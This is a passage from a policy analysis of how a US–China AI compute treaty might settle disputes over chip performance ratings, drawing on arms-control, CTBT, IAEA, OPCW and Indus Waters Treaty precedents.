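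The START commission then worked out how to tell two nearly identical missiles apart, as recorded in the United States Government's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Conversion Procedures and the Manner of Accountability* (2007). Russia declared that it converted a Topol-M test launcher for the RS-24 by replacing cabling and boxes of launch equipment. It promised to mark the launcher with paint and supply a photograph. RS-24 canisters leaving the Votkinsk factory would have a removable section at the front, painted red, and a four-digit number on the left side. The United States agreed that these measures were enough and that inspectors at the factory gate needed no new procedures.

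This was a neat technical solution, but it didn't enforce the rule. Inspectors could use the red section to tell which missile a canister held, but it didn't affect how many warheads the missile could carry. Two governments may be entitled to treat each other this leniently when no one else depends on the limit. In a compute treaty with many members, the other members would have good reason to object if Washington and Beijing excused each other's chips in the same way.

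The dispute over the 9M729 cruise missile was the most like the one over Chip X, because it was about what a weapon could do. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The United States agreed that Russia had never tested the 9M729 to a prohibited range from its mobile launcher, but believed that Russia had tested the same missile to such a range from a fixed launcher. The treaty allowed such tests only for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia apparently insisted that the missile on the fixed launcher was a different one. Podvig and Woolf call the treaty's definition of a cruise missile's range capability "rather vague", and inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001.

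The INF commission contributed almost nothing to settling the dispute. The United States raised its concerns with Russia in 2013 and made them public in 2014, but the commission did not meet to discuss them until late 2016. The United States didn't name the missile until late 2017. It never gave Russia or the public its evidence that the two missiles were identical, although it shared the evidence with some allies. Russia denied the accusations and complained about American drones, target missiles and launchers. The United States declared a material breach in December 2018 and gave notice of withdrawal on February 2, 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

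Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, counts the failure to use the commission among the reasons for the treaty's collapse, though he says nobody can know whether using it would have saved the treaty. But it is hard to put much of the blame on procedure. According to Podvig and Woolf, the Obama administration's diplomacy apparently depended on Russia first admitting a violation, which Russia wasn't prepared to do. Russia also had longstanding reservations about the treaty, and the Trump administration was skeptical of arms control in general.

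How a government frames its complaint may therefore matter as much as where it takes it. The RS-24 complaint never became a formal accusation, so Russia could make changes without admitting to anything. A chip treaty could encourage such changes by letting a party ask for a new rating without alleging cheating. The comparison also suggests that a challenger should show its evidence early. That should be easier with chips than with missiles, because a challenger that has learned about the cap from a spy can buy a Chip X, if it is sold abroad, and test it to prove the point.

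### The council in the MIRI draft

The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would apply the same principle in a larger organization. An Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would govern the agreement on behalf of all its members. All "proactive" council decisions require consensus. A Coalition Technical Body operates under the council, which appoints its Director-General for four years and can recall them. The technical body can propose changes to technical definitions, but either member of the council can veto its decisions.

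Under the draft's dispute article, any party may raise a concern about possible non-compliance or merely an "ambiguous situation". The other party must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as a model, allows ten days for a reply, but Scher and colleagues halved this because digital developments spread quickly. If the reply doesn't resolve the concern, the party that raised it can ask the council to help adjudicate. The council can then have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.

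These deadlines apply only to the opening exchange. The council has no deadline for reaching a decision, and the Krasnoyarsk case stalled at that stage for six years. Inspections also depend on consensus. Once the council approves a challenge inspection, the host must grant access within 24 hours, but the host may be one of the two governments that must approve it.

The draft also does not require a council member to step aside when it is a party to the dispute. If China challenged an American rating, the United States would vote on its own case, and vice versa. A recusal rule would not help much while the council has two members, because the government that brought the challenge would then decide it alone. Majority voting wouldn't help either, since both members would still have to agree. Either reform would make sense only if the council admitted other states, which the draft permits.

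The draft has one way around a deadlock. If inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General can make certain changes at once, but they lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them, and either member can block approval. This provision covers the thresholds for training runs, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research, with no mention of chip ratings.

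A determined Director-General could perhaps use the power over cluster size instead. With Chip X still at its declared rating of 8,000 TPP, lowering the limit from 16 to 10 H100-equivalents would cut the number of chips allowed at an unmonitored site from 31 to 19, which is the number the challenger wants. But it would also cut the limit for ordinary H100s from 16 chips to 10, and every owner with a cluster between the two limits would have to declare a facility because of a dispute about someone else's chip. The old limit would return after a month unless both governments agreed to keep the new one. Adding chip ratings to the list of emergency powers would be simpler.

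If the council can't agree, the draft allows parties to act unilaterally. A party with credible evidence that another is working toward superintelligence in violation of the agreement may take "Protective Actions", which can go as far as sabotage and military strikes. Except in emergencies, milder steps such as trade restrictions and sanctions come first. Scher and colleagues hope that their short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting alone. A dispute over one chip's speed would presumably lead to trade restrictions long before anything worse. But without a deadline for the ruling, a government could wait indefinitely.

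### Chip X before the council

Suppose the challenging party brings Chip X to this council as an ambiguous situation, without accusing anyone. Within five days the declaring party sends the maker's data sheet and a description of the firmware lock. It has no time for a test like the two-country one described earlier, so it will probably defend the 500 TFLOP/s figure with the arguments it already had.

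The challenging party then asks the council to order a test. Under the consensus rule, the declaring party apparently has to agree even to this. It might agree if it is confident in the cap, or if it has a complaint pending against one of the challenger's chips. If it refused, it would lose some credibility, but the rating wouldn't change.

If the test goes ahead, its result may settle the matter. If an ordinary technician removes the cap in an afternoon and the chip runs at 800 TFLOP/s for hours, the declaring party would be in the same position as the Soviet representatives who could no longer defend their claim that their radar was for space tracking. It could still argue that the treaty rates chips as sold, but the argument would look much weaker. If the cap withstands every attempt, the challenger may accept a rating of 500 TFLOP/s for chips that users can't unlock.

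The outside laboratory may also fail to remove a cap that the maker could remove if its government ordered it to. More testing won't resolve this, so the two governments have to negotiate.

They might follow the example of the red-painted section by giving the capped chips a distinct product number and firmware version. Each chip would count at 500 while its lock is intact and at 800 otherwise. But inspectors could see the missile canister as it left the factory, while someone could unlock Chip X years after it was sold. Inspectors would therefore have to read the firmware where the chip is running, and the sites at issue are the small ones that the draft leaves unmonitored. The bargain would work only if the declaring party also accepted occasional visits to some of those sites.

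They might also split the difference. At 650 TFLOP/s, Chip X would have a TPP of 10,400, and an unmonitored site could hold 24 of them. If the owners removed the caps, those 24 chips would amount to 19.4 H100-equivalents, still about a fifth over the limit. If the caps held, the site would have only 12.1. The compromise rating is wrong whichever government is right about the chip, because it matches the chip's performance neither with the caps nor without them. Diplomats may still find it attractive because it is less wrong than the worst outcome for either government.

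### What consensus offers and what it costs

Joint commissions appeal to secretive governments mainly because no outsider has to see anything. A chip maker might let a few officials examine its firmware under strict limits on how they use what they learn, like the START rule on the SS-25 photographs. But this protects secrets mainly from third parties. In a two-country commission, the other side's officials work for the rival government, and Chinese and American chip designers worry about each other more than about anyone else. The 9M729 case suggests a similar problem for the challenger, which may prefer to lose a dispute rather than reveal how it got its information.

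The better argument for consensus is probably acceptance. A government that has agreed to a rating has no adverse ruling to explain at home, and its own officials will have helped set the number they must enforce. After Gorbachev conceded, the United States didn't need a tribunal to make him dismantle the radar. Whether states comply more with bodies they control is a larger empirical question, but a procedure is useless if neither government will sign it, and consensus requires less of both than any of the alternatives.

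A commission can also settle several problems as a package. A court has to decide the case before it, but two governments could settle Chip X together with a disputed chip from the other side and a common rule for all firmware caps. Each would give something up and could show its public what it had gained. The Krasnoyarsk dispute ended roughly this way, because the Soviet government wanted progress on START more than the radar.

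The same freedom could make the ratings unreliable. If one government can offer a lower tariff in return for a lenient rating, the rating no longer reflects the chip's performance. After a few such deals, two sites with the same number of H100-equivalents on paper could have very different computing power. Smaller members of the treaty would rely on those totals without having taken part in the deals. The United States and China do not currently separate AI from trade in their negotiations. They held their first dialogue on AI within their economic and trade talks, in a round that also covered tariff cuts and plans for a trade council and an investment council, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

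A narrower forum would reduce the temptation to trade chip ratings for concessions on other issues, such as tariffs. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing channel modeled partly on the two countries' military maritime consultations. They argue that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. Their advice is about AI incidents, but it seems to apply to a ratings commission too. The commission could let governments trade one chip's rating against another's while keeping tariffs off its agenda, though leaders could still link the two in private. It could also require the treaty's records to show every agreed rating next to the laboratory's test report, so that a rating the test results didn't support would at least be embarrassing.

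Delay is a more serious problem for chips than it was for missiles and radars. The disputes over Krasnoyarsk and the 9M729 each lasted about six years. If the challenger was right but Chip X kept its declared rating for that long, an unmonitored site with 31 unlocked chips could complete four forbidden training runs of 10^24 operations, one after another. By then the maker would probably have stopped selling the chip.

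Part of the delay is avoidable. Sokov observes that the US–Russian strategic stability dialogue after 2010 usually met twice a year for a day or two, which left time for little more than exchanging formal statements. During the Cold War, delegations met daily for weeks or months and had time to ask questions and learn what worried the other side. A chip commission in permanent session, with engineers on both delegations, could settle most measurement disputes in weeks. But Sokov also warns that arms control can't be isolated from the wider relationship. In 2022 the United States declined to resume promising working groups on arms control because of Russia's attack on Ukraine, and when it changed its mind the next year, Russia refused. A crisis over Taiwan could stop a chip commission from meeting just as quickly.

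Because a joint commission settles disputes by consensus, a government that gains from a low rating can attend every meeting, answer every question on time and still veto any settlement. It may hold back for fear that the other side will block its own complaints in turn. But this restraint works only if both sides have roughly as much to lose, and it can turn into an exchange of accusations. Moscow answered the complaint about Krasnoyarsk with one about American radars in Greenland and Britain. Podvig and Woolf think Moscow's complaint had some technical merit, but it neither produced a trade nor got those radars removed.

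## What a technical secretariat may decide

In a joint commission, a government that can veto a settlement can usually also veto the test. A treaty could avoid this by giving the testing to a technical secretariat. The treaty would then have to specify what the staff may do with the results. It could let them collect data and pass it on, publish findings, propose a rating, or set a rating that binds both governments unless someone overturns it. The table assumes tests show that users can remove Chip X's speed cap.

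| Authority | Closest real example | What happens to Chip X |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Nuclear test-ban data center | Both governments receive the same test records, and the rating stays at 8,000 TPP |
| Publish findings | Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates | The staff report that the cap comes off, and the rating stays at 8,000 until governments act |
| Propose a rating | Technical body in the MIRI draft | The staff propose 12,800, and either government can block it |
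| Set a rating | Some inspection decisions under the test-ban treaty | The rating becomes 12,800 unless enough governments vote it down in time |

### Collecting data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has 187 signatories but has not entered into force, so its International Data Centre operates provisionally, according to CTBTO (2025), the organization preparing to implement it. The center receives readings from a worldwide network of stations that detect shock waves and sample the air for radioactive particles. It lists the events it detects, with estimates and their uncertainties, and screens out those that look like earthquakes or other non-nuclear events. It also scores how well each event fits the screening criteria.

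Under the treaty's protocol, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, the center supplies its products "without prejudice to final judgements" about what an event was. Member states make those judgments. The center can publish figures suggesting that an event was not an earthquake, but it can't declare that a particular country tested a bomb.

A state may also ask the center to apply the state's own screening criteria, or even to install the state's software. The output counts as the requesting state's product. A chip secretariat could copy this arrangement. It could use one set of measurements to calculate Chip X's rating by the American convention for one government and by the Chinese convention for the other, without endorsing either. If the ratings differed, both governments would know that their dispute was about the conventions rather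 than the chip.

With only this authority, the staff would draw samples of Chip X, test them with and without the cap, and send both governments identical logs. Neither government would have to trust the other's laboratory, but the rating would remain at 8,000 TPP.

The treaty would also have to specify who can order a test. Under the test-ban treaty, an Executive Council of elected member states decides whether to approve an on-site inspection. The requesting state and the state to be inspected may join the debate but not vote, according to the text published by CTBTO. That rule works because many other states can still vote, but it would leave no voters in a council of two.

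### Publishing findings

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether countries are diverting nuclear material from civilian programs, and the agency's Director General reports what they find to a Board of Governors made up of 35 member states. The board decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement and whether to report the case to the UN Security Council.

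Years can pass between the staff's finding and the board's decision. In November 2003, the Director General reported that Iran had repeatedly failed, over a long period, to declare nuclear material and activities. The board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, and it reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. European governments were negotiating with Iran in the meantime, and the board held back while there was some chance of a deal.

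According to Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council in the MIRI draft is modeled on the IAEA's board. That board can outvote a member, but under the draft the declaring party could block any response to a damaging report on Chip X.

The report would still change the argument. The staff might find that a technician can remove the cap in an afternoon, that the unlocked chip sustains 616 TFLOP/s, and that its clock speed and arithmetic units imply a peak of 800 TFLOP/s. The declaring party could then no longer present the cap as secure. Other treaty members, who may have no access to the chip, could use the findings to make their own estimates of what unmonitored sites can do.

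The parties would have to agree beforehand on a standard of proof, and their choice could decide the case. Investigators of chemical attacks use "reasonable grounds", the usual standard for international fact-finding bodies. A calculated peak of 800 TFLOP/s would probably meet that standard. If the rules counted only measured speeds, the staff would have to use 616 TFLOP/s instead.

### Proposing a rating

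To propose a number, the staff must interpret the rule as well as establish the facts. They might propose 12,800 TPP, based on the calculated peak, or 9,856, based on the fastest laboratory run. Under the lower figure, an unmonitored site could hold 25 chips. If the hardware can reach 800 TFLOP/s, those 25 chips would amount to about 20 H100-equivalents, a quarter over the limit.

The technical body in the MIRI draft has roughly this authority. Its proposal for Chip X would give the negotiators a number to start from, and a government that wanted to split the difference at 650 TFLOP/s would have to explain why the staff were wrong. But that government could also veto the proposal, and the chip would stay at 8,000.

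The test-ban treaty handles objections to technical changes better. Any member may propose a change. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate it, and the Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the council recommends adoption and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. If a member does object, the proposal goes to the conference of all members, which can approve it by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus. Ordinary amendments, by contrast, fail if a single member votes against them.

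If chip ratings sat in a technical annex with similar rules, the declaring party could delay a new rating for Chip X but not block it alone. It might argue that the change isn't merely technical, because a higher rating would bring more of its data centers under inspection. As under the test-ban treaty, the conference of members would decide that question too. A chip treaty would need much shorter periods, because even an unopposed change under the test-ban treaty normally takes effect 180 days after members are notified of its approval, and the whole process can last about a year.

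### Setting a rating that stands unless overturned

In a few situations, the test-ban treaty lets the inspectors' position stand unless governments on the Executive Council vote it down. The inspection team must send the council a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all council members votes within 72 hours to stop it. If the team later recommends ending the inspection, that recommendation stands unless two-thirds of the council rejects it within 72 hours.

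These powers concern how an inspection proceeds, not whether a state broke the treaty. A chip rating would bind even a state that objected to it. The test-ban organization, the IAEA and the chemical weapons secretariat cannot set a number that binds states in this way, so a secretariat with that authority would go well beyond these precedents.

Suppose the staff rate Chip X at 12,800 TPP and the rating takes effect after 30 days. Owners with more than 19 of the chips at one site would have to declare the site or remove some of them, even if the declaring party disagreed with the rating. Whether the rating lasted would then depend on who could overturn it.

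If either government alone could overturn a rating, the staff would in practice only be making a proposal. The MIRI draft has this limitation even where the council delegates specific powers to the technical body. If both governments had to agree, the declaring party could not get the staff's mistakes corrected without its rival's consent. The remaining option is a vote of the wider membership, which would protect the secretariat from any single government but might lead members to vote by bloc on a question about firmware.

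### The 2018 vote on chemical attacks

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has already had a dispute over what its staff may decide. Its fact-finding mission in Syria could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who had used them. A joint investigation with the United Nations named those responsible, but it ended in 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council.

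In June 2018, Britain and 30 other countries asked a special session of the OPCW's members to give the job to the secretariat. McLeish recounts in *Chemical weapons* that the members defeated five amendments and then passed the proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. The United States voted in favor, while China, Russia and India voted against. The 82 supporters cast 77 percent of the votes for or against, but they were fewer than half of the organization's 193 members.

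Russia rejected the result at once. Kalamanov (2018), in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, argued that no part of the OPCW had a mandate to assign blame and that members could create one only by amending the convention. He also argued that attribution is part of coercive action against states, which only the Security Council may take. Russia could have blocked either route, because it has a veto in the Security Council and any member can block an amendment.

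Supporters replied that the convention already covered attribution. The decision relied on the conference's existing duty to oversee how the convention works and to review compliance. The investigators' mandate is also narrower than Russia's objection implies. According to their latest report, OPCW (2026), they establish facts, and only the member states can make final findings of non-compliance. This is a good answer to the charge of coercion, since a report imposes nothing by itself, but a weaker one on consent, because governments that joined in the 1990s had not clearly agreed to let the staff name attackers.

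The investigators have published five reports, four blaming the Syrian air force and one blaming the Islamic State. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* describes the reaction to the first report, published in April 2020. Russia's foreign ministry accused the investigators of violating the principles of unbiased investigation, while Wyn Bowen, a former weapons inspector, saw a concerted Russian effort to undermine the convention.

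The fifth report, published in January 2026, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder near Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 named people. The investigators can't compel anyone to provide evidence, and Syria first gave them access after the Assad government fell in December 2024.

The punishment also came from governments. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights in the organization until the Director-General reported that Syria had completed a list of measures, according to OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). Syria regained its vote in July 2026, and the organization cited a "change in circumstances" (Taha, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026). The decision had 66 co-sponsors, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision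 by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

The two governments could base a compromise for chips on the terms of the suspension. They could agree in advance to count a capped chip at its capped speed until the secretariat reports that users can remove the cap, and at its full speed afterwards. The staff would decide only the factual question of whether users can remove the cap. Both governments would have accepted the rule that sets the consequence before they knew whose chip it would affect.

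The 2018 vote also shows the risk of adding powers later. The United States and China were on opposite sides, and either could regard a new power for a chip secretariat as a change to the terms it had agreed to. If the staff are to set ratings, the original treaty should authorize it.

### Staff, money and pressure

The test-ban treaty has typical rules for protecting a secretariat's independence. The member states appoint the Director-General for four years, renewable once. The Director-General must hire staff mainly for their competence and integrity, but also recruit from as many countries as possible. The staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* puts the staff at about 270 people from 70 countries.

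No member of an inspection team may be a citizen of the state that requested the inspection or of the state being inspected. In a dispute over Chip X, that rule would exclude both Americans and Chinese, and therefore much of the world's expertise in AI chips. The two-term limit also has a weakness. Under the MIRI draft, either government could prevent a second term, so a Director-General who wants one has a reason not to offend either of them. A single, longer term would remove that incentive.

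A secretariat also needs money. Members of the test-ban organization pay according to the United Nations scale, and a member loses its vote if it owes at least two full years of contributions. The same penalty would be awkward for a council of two governments, because suspending one government's vote would give the other sole control.

States that fail to stop a secretariat from gaining a power can still try to block its funding, as happened with the OPCW's 2019 budget. The draft included money for the new investigations, and when the Executive Council considered it in October 2018, states that had opposed the June decision opposed that funding. The council voted 27 to 5 in favor, with 8 abstentions, but the budget failed by one vote because it needed the support of two-thirds of all 41 members.

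The budget passed because the conference of all members, not the council, made the final decision. In November, the conference rejected amendments from Russia and Iran and approved the budget by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions. In a separate vote, it created a fund for the computer systems that the investigations needed. China and Russia also proposed a working group to review how the organization would carry out the June decision, but the conference rejected this by 82 votes to 30, with 31 abstentions.

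Under the MIRI draft, the same maneuver would probably succeed. Its council adopts the budget by consensus, and the council's members provide the regular funding. A government unhappy about Chip X could therefore refuse to approve next year's budget, and no wider conference could overrule it. The treaty could let the previous year's budget continue until both governments agreed on a new one. That would stop a veto from closing the laboratory, but it wouldn't make a government pay its share. A reserve large enough to cover a year or two of testing would give the staff some protection if a government withheld its payment.

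Pressure can also be covert. In April 2018, Dutch intelligence caught Russian military intelligence officers with Wi-Fi interception equipment near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague and expelled them the same day. The Director-General reported no evidence that they had obtained any information. A chip secretariat that held unreleased firmware or design files would be an even more tempting target, because those files are worth stealing for commercial as well as political reasons.

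### Is a permanent staff worth the risk?

The best argument for a secretariat is consistency. The same engineers could test the H100, Huawei's chips and Chip X with the same methods, and keep the records. After they had dealt with one removable speed cap, the next chip maker would have a good idea of how they would treat another.

A standing laboratory could also start work within days, without waiting for diplomats to find experts and agree on a method, but its speed would depend on access. The investigation of Kafr Zeita ran from March 2024 to December 2025, although the organization had held the remnants of the cylinder since 2017. Testing a chip is much simpler, but a maker that was slow to supply samples could still delay the staff by months.

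A permanent staff may adopt a method that happens to favor one country's designs, and every rating would then contain the same bias. Capture is also a serious risk, because the secretariat's chip engineers may have worked for the companies whose products they test, or may hope to work there next. Publishing the test code and letting both governments repeat the tests would help outsiders detect favoritism.

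The secretariat's mission could also grow. Staff who rate chips on arithmetic speed would soon notice that memory and the connections between chips matter too. They might be right, but adjusting ratings to reflect these factors would change the metric without an amendment. The treaty could prevent this by setting the formula in its text and letting staff apply it but not change it. Staff could still recommend a better formula to the governments.

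The hardest problem is that the staff would depend on information from the states they are supposed to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews AI rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain and finds that all have relied on developers' own figures for training compute, without an independent technical means of checking them. It also describes proposals for an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA, and argues that such a regime should aim for hardware that reveals tampering because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic.

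Chips might eventually report their own activity. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined adversary because firmware can access them and they were built for debugging. Purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. In the near future, a secretariat would have to rely on samples, design documents and its own tests to assess a disputed chip.

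Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, emphasize that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. International inspectors could count the chips in data centers and install cameras to make sure declared chips stay there. This would work well for counting, but an inspector who counts 31 units of Chip X still doesn't know how fast they are. The report also proposes data centers that all parties trust, where inspectors could rerun part of a declared workload without leaking secrets. A secretariat could also test chips there.

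All of this requires the monitored governments to cooperate. The declaring party might supply samples of Chip X but withhold the design documents that would reveal its theoretical peak. A secretariat that could only publish findings could do no more than report the gap. If the secretariat could set ratings, the treaty could let it use the highest figure consistent with the evidence until the documents arrived. The declaring party would then gain nothing by withholding them.

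## Binding decision by a neutral expert

A secretariat that sets ratings needs a permanent staff, a budget and a governing body that might interfere with both. Two governments that don't want such an institution could instead promise in the treaty to accept the decision of one specialist, appointed when a dispute arises. An independent chip engineer would test Chip X and set its rating, and neither government could veto the result.

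### Expert determination and arbitration

Businesses have long used this method, which lawyers call expert determination. Two shareholders who can't agree on a price may let an accountant value the company. A builder and a client may let an engineer decide whether the concrete meets the specification.

The expert answers one defined question and may investigate it independently, by running tests or drawing on professional knowledge. An arbitrator usually decides a whole dispute, including what the contract means, based on the evidence and arguments the parties present. Arbitrators normally have to give reasons, while an expert has to only if the contract requires it.

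Courts rarely correct an expert who gets the answer wrong. In English law they generally step in only if the expert acted fraudulently, was biased or answered a different question from the one the parties asked. Arbitral awards are also hard to overturn, but arbitration statutes protect the loser against unfair procedure. An expert's decision binds the parties as a term of their contract, so if the loser refuses to comply, the winner must sue for breach, whereas the winner of an arbitration can ask courts in most countries to enforce the award under the New York Convention of 1958.

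When the parties are states, they can't count on a domestic court to enforce either kind of decision, so a chip treaty would have to settle all these points in its text. It would be hard to decide how fully the expert should explain a rating. A rating of 12,800 TPP with no explanation would leave the maker of the next capped chip guessing how it will be rated, but a full explanation could disclose how the firmware lock works. The expert could publish the method and give the two governments the sensitive details in a confidential annex. The treaty could also allow a short period for correcting slips such as arithmetical errors, without reopening the expert's judgment.

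### The Indus Waters Treaty

India and Pakistan, which have fought several wars, agreed in 1960 to let an engineer overrule either of them on certain questions. Their Indus Waters Treaty, which the World Bank also signed, gives Pakistan most of the water in three western rivers, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab. India, which lies upstream, may build hydroelectric plants on these rivers, but only within design limits that keep it from storing much water.

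One limit is on pondage, the small volume of water a plant may hold back to generate more power when demand is high. Pondage may not exceed twice the amount required for the plant's "firm power", roughly the power it can rely on when the river is low. Like a chip's TPP, the limit is calculated from a formula, and engineers can disagree about the inputs.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on Certain Issues Pertaining to the Competence of the Neutral Expert* (2025) reproduces the dispute procedure of the Indus Waters Treaty. (The Court provides administrative support for such cases but does not decide them.) Every question goes first to the Permanent Indus Commission, in which each government has one commissioner, ordinarily a senior engineer. It resembles the joint commissions of arms control treaties, except that either commissioner can take an unresolved question outside the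 commission.

Either commissioner can ask for a neutral expert if the question is one of the 23 listed in an annex to the treaty. The commissioners then have two weeks to write a joint statement of the points at issue. If they can't, each may send a separate one. The governments have one month to choose an expert together. If they don't, an outside appointing authority chooses. The governments may name this person or body in advance. Otherwise, the World Bank chooses the expert after consulting both governments.

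Questions that are not on the list go to negotiation and then, if either government asks, to a court of arbitration.

| | Neutral expert | Court of arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One highly qualified engineer | A tribunal with seven seats |
| Questions | 23 listed questions, and some about costs | Other disputes about the treaty, including those the expert passes on |
| Power over its own jurisdiction | Decides whether a question is on the list | Decides every question about its jurisdiction |
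| Legal effect | Final on the particular matter, for both governments and any court of arbitration | Final for both governments on that dispute |

The expert sets the procedure but must give both governments an adequate hearing. The expert may award compensation only if both governments ask for it. If the decision raises a new question outside the expert's authority, that question goes through the process for reaching the court.

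A chip treaty could use a much shorter list. It might cover the speed a chip sustains in a given number format, whether a technician with specified tools can remove a cap, and whether two product versions contain the same silicon. Either government could then get a binding answer on these points without the other's consent, which it could not get from the council in the MIRI draft.

### Baglihar

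India and Pakistan first used this procedure in their dispute over Baglihar, a 450-megawatt Indian plant on the Chenab. After talks failed at several levels, Pakistan asked the World Bank in January 2005 to appoint an expert. In May the bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss civil engineer who taught in Lausanne. He met with the two governments five times and visited the dam site and a hydraulic model in Roorkee, India, according to the Embassy of India's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert*.

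Pakistan objected to the pondage, the height of the openings that feed the turbines, and the freeboard, which is the distance from the water surface to the top of the dam. Water Power Magazine gives Lafitte's figure for pondage, and Kashmir Life's *Baglihar* gives his changes to the dam.

| Question | India's design | Pakistan's position | Lafitte's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pondage (million cubic meters) | 37.5 | 6.22 | 32.56 |
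| Freeboard (meters) | 4.5 | Too high | 3.0 |
| Level of turbine intakes (meters) | 818 | Too low | 821 |

The two governments' figures for pondage differed by a factor of six. Lafitte set a figure 84 percent of the way from Pakistan's number to India's, which required India to reduce its planned pondage by about 13 percent.

He announced the decision on February 12, 2007, 21 months after his appointment, and both governments claimed to have won. A US diplomatic cable published by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the Indian press celebrated the decision as a vindication. India's government said the changes all arose from calculations and did not affect the treaty's basic principles. According to Business Recorder's *Baglihar dam design violates treaty* (2007), Pakistan's water minister told reporters that the expert had found that India's design violated the treaty, and urged India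 to respect the verdict because it was binding on both countries.

Part of the reason may be that Lafitte had several questions to answer. Kashmir Life counts six determinations, three for each government. A chip rating is a single number, so it would be more obvious which government had lost. But an expert could make separate findings on the lock, the sustained speed and the number format, which might not all favor the same side. India also had little to lose by complying, because it could keep most of its design. A government told to count Chip X at 1.6 times the declared rating would lose more by complying.

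The acceptance also did not extend to Lafitte's method, and this became important later. At a commission meeting in 2014, Pakistan's commissioner agreed that Lafitte's decision was final for Baglihar but said that his method for calculating pondage had a major flaw. The commissioner complained that Lafitte had taken his definition of firm power from an engineering society when the treaty contained its own. India's commissioner wanted to use the same method as a guideline for other dams.

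### Kishenganga and Ratle

That disagreement arose again over two more Indian plants, Kishenganga on a tributary of the Jhelum and Ratle on the Chenab. India planned pondage of 7.55 million cubic meters at Kishenganga and 23.86 million at Ratle. The two governments also disagreed about intakes, outlets and spillways at both plants and about freeboard at Ratle.

India and Pakistan could not agree on whether a neutral expert or a court of arbitration should decide their dispute. Pakistan asked for a neutral expert in July 2015, withdrew the request in February 2016 and asked for a court of arbitration that August. India asked for a neutral expert that autumn. In December 2016 the World Bank, worried about contradictory rulings, paused both requests. It made both sets of appointments in October 2022, choosing Michel Lino, a dam engineer, as the expert. The bank had suggested Lino in 2016, and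 Pakistan had said it had no objection to him if there was to be an expert at all, so the six-year delay was caused by the disagreement over procedure.

An outside appointing authority is supposed to prevent deadlock, but the one under the Indus Waters Treaty caused a long delay because the treaty did not clearly state what to do with two competing requests. Under the treaty, a question cannot go to the court of arbitration while an expert is dealing with it. India relied on that clause, but the court held that it did not apply to an earlier request for arbitration. According to *The Indus Waters Treaty* (Sanan, 2025), the court considered that it would have had to decline only if the expert had been appointed first and on the same issues. Sanan compares the treaty to construction contracts that send differences to an expert before arbitration, but notes that it lacks their clear order of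 priority.

Lino ruled on January 7, 2025, that he could decide all the points India had raised and nothing in the treaty prevented parallel proceedings. Pakistan had asked him at least to wait for the court. He acknowledged that a court might be better suited to some questions of interpretation, but he could not know whether its ruling would settle the points before him. India had also said it would ignore whatever the court decided.

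India had won the argument about jurisdiction in the procedure it had chosen. Yet in May and June 2025 it told Lino that it was keeping the whole treaty "in abeyance" and asked him to suspend his work. He refused because a suspension would have let one government decide alone when the case stopped and restarted, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026). India then withdrew, though it may return at any time, and Lino held a five-day meeting in Vienna without it in November 2025.

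By then India had submitted its main written argument, in August 2023, and a site visit to both plants had taken place, in June 2024. Lino could therefore question Pakistan about India's case as well as its own. A chip expert would be in a much worse position if the declaring party walked out before handing over samples. The treaty should therefore require sealed chips, firmware and design documents at the start, while both governments are still taking part.

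A walkout would still make the work slower and less reliable. India has not supplied the updated construction schedule that Lino ordered. He has since brought in modeling specialists. According to a document from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, Pakistan accepted their independence but noted that they had never designed this type of plant in the Himalayas, and India did not comment. At the start of 2026, Lino planned to issue his final decision around the end of January 2027. It is now due in July 2027 (Ahmed and Saaliq, 2026, *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan*).

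The parallel court has carried on with five members because India never appointed any. In August 2025 it ruled on how to interpret the design limits for all new Indian plants of this type on the western rivers, and on May 15, 2026 it ruled in more detail on how to calculate maximum pondage. On August 31 it held that the treaty remains in force, and it restricted concrete work at Ratle until 90 days after Lino's decision. ThePrint reports that India calls the court "illegally constituted" and rejects its orders. The New Indian Express' *MEA says Indus Waters Treaty stance unchanged* (2026) reported that India's position on the treaty was unchanged on November 20.

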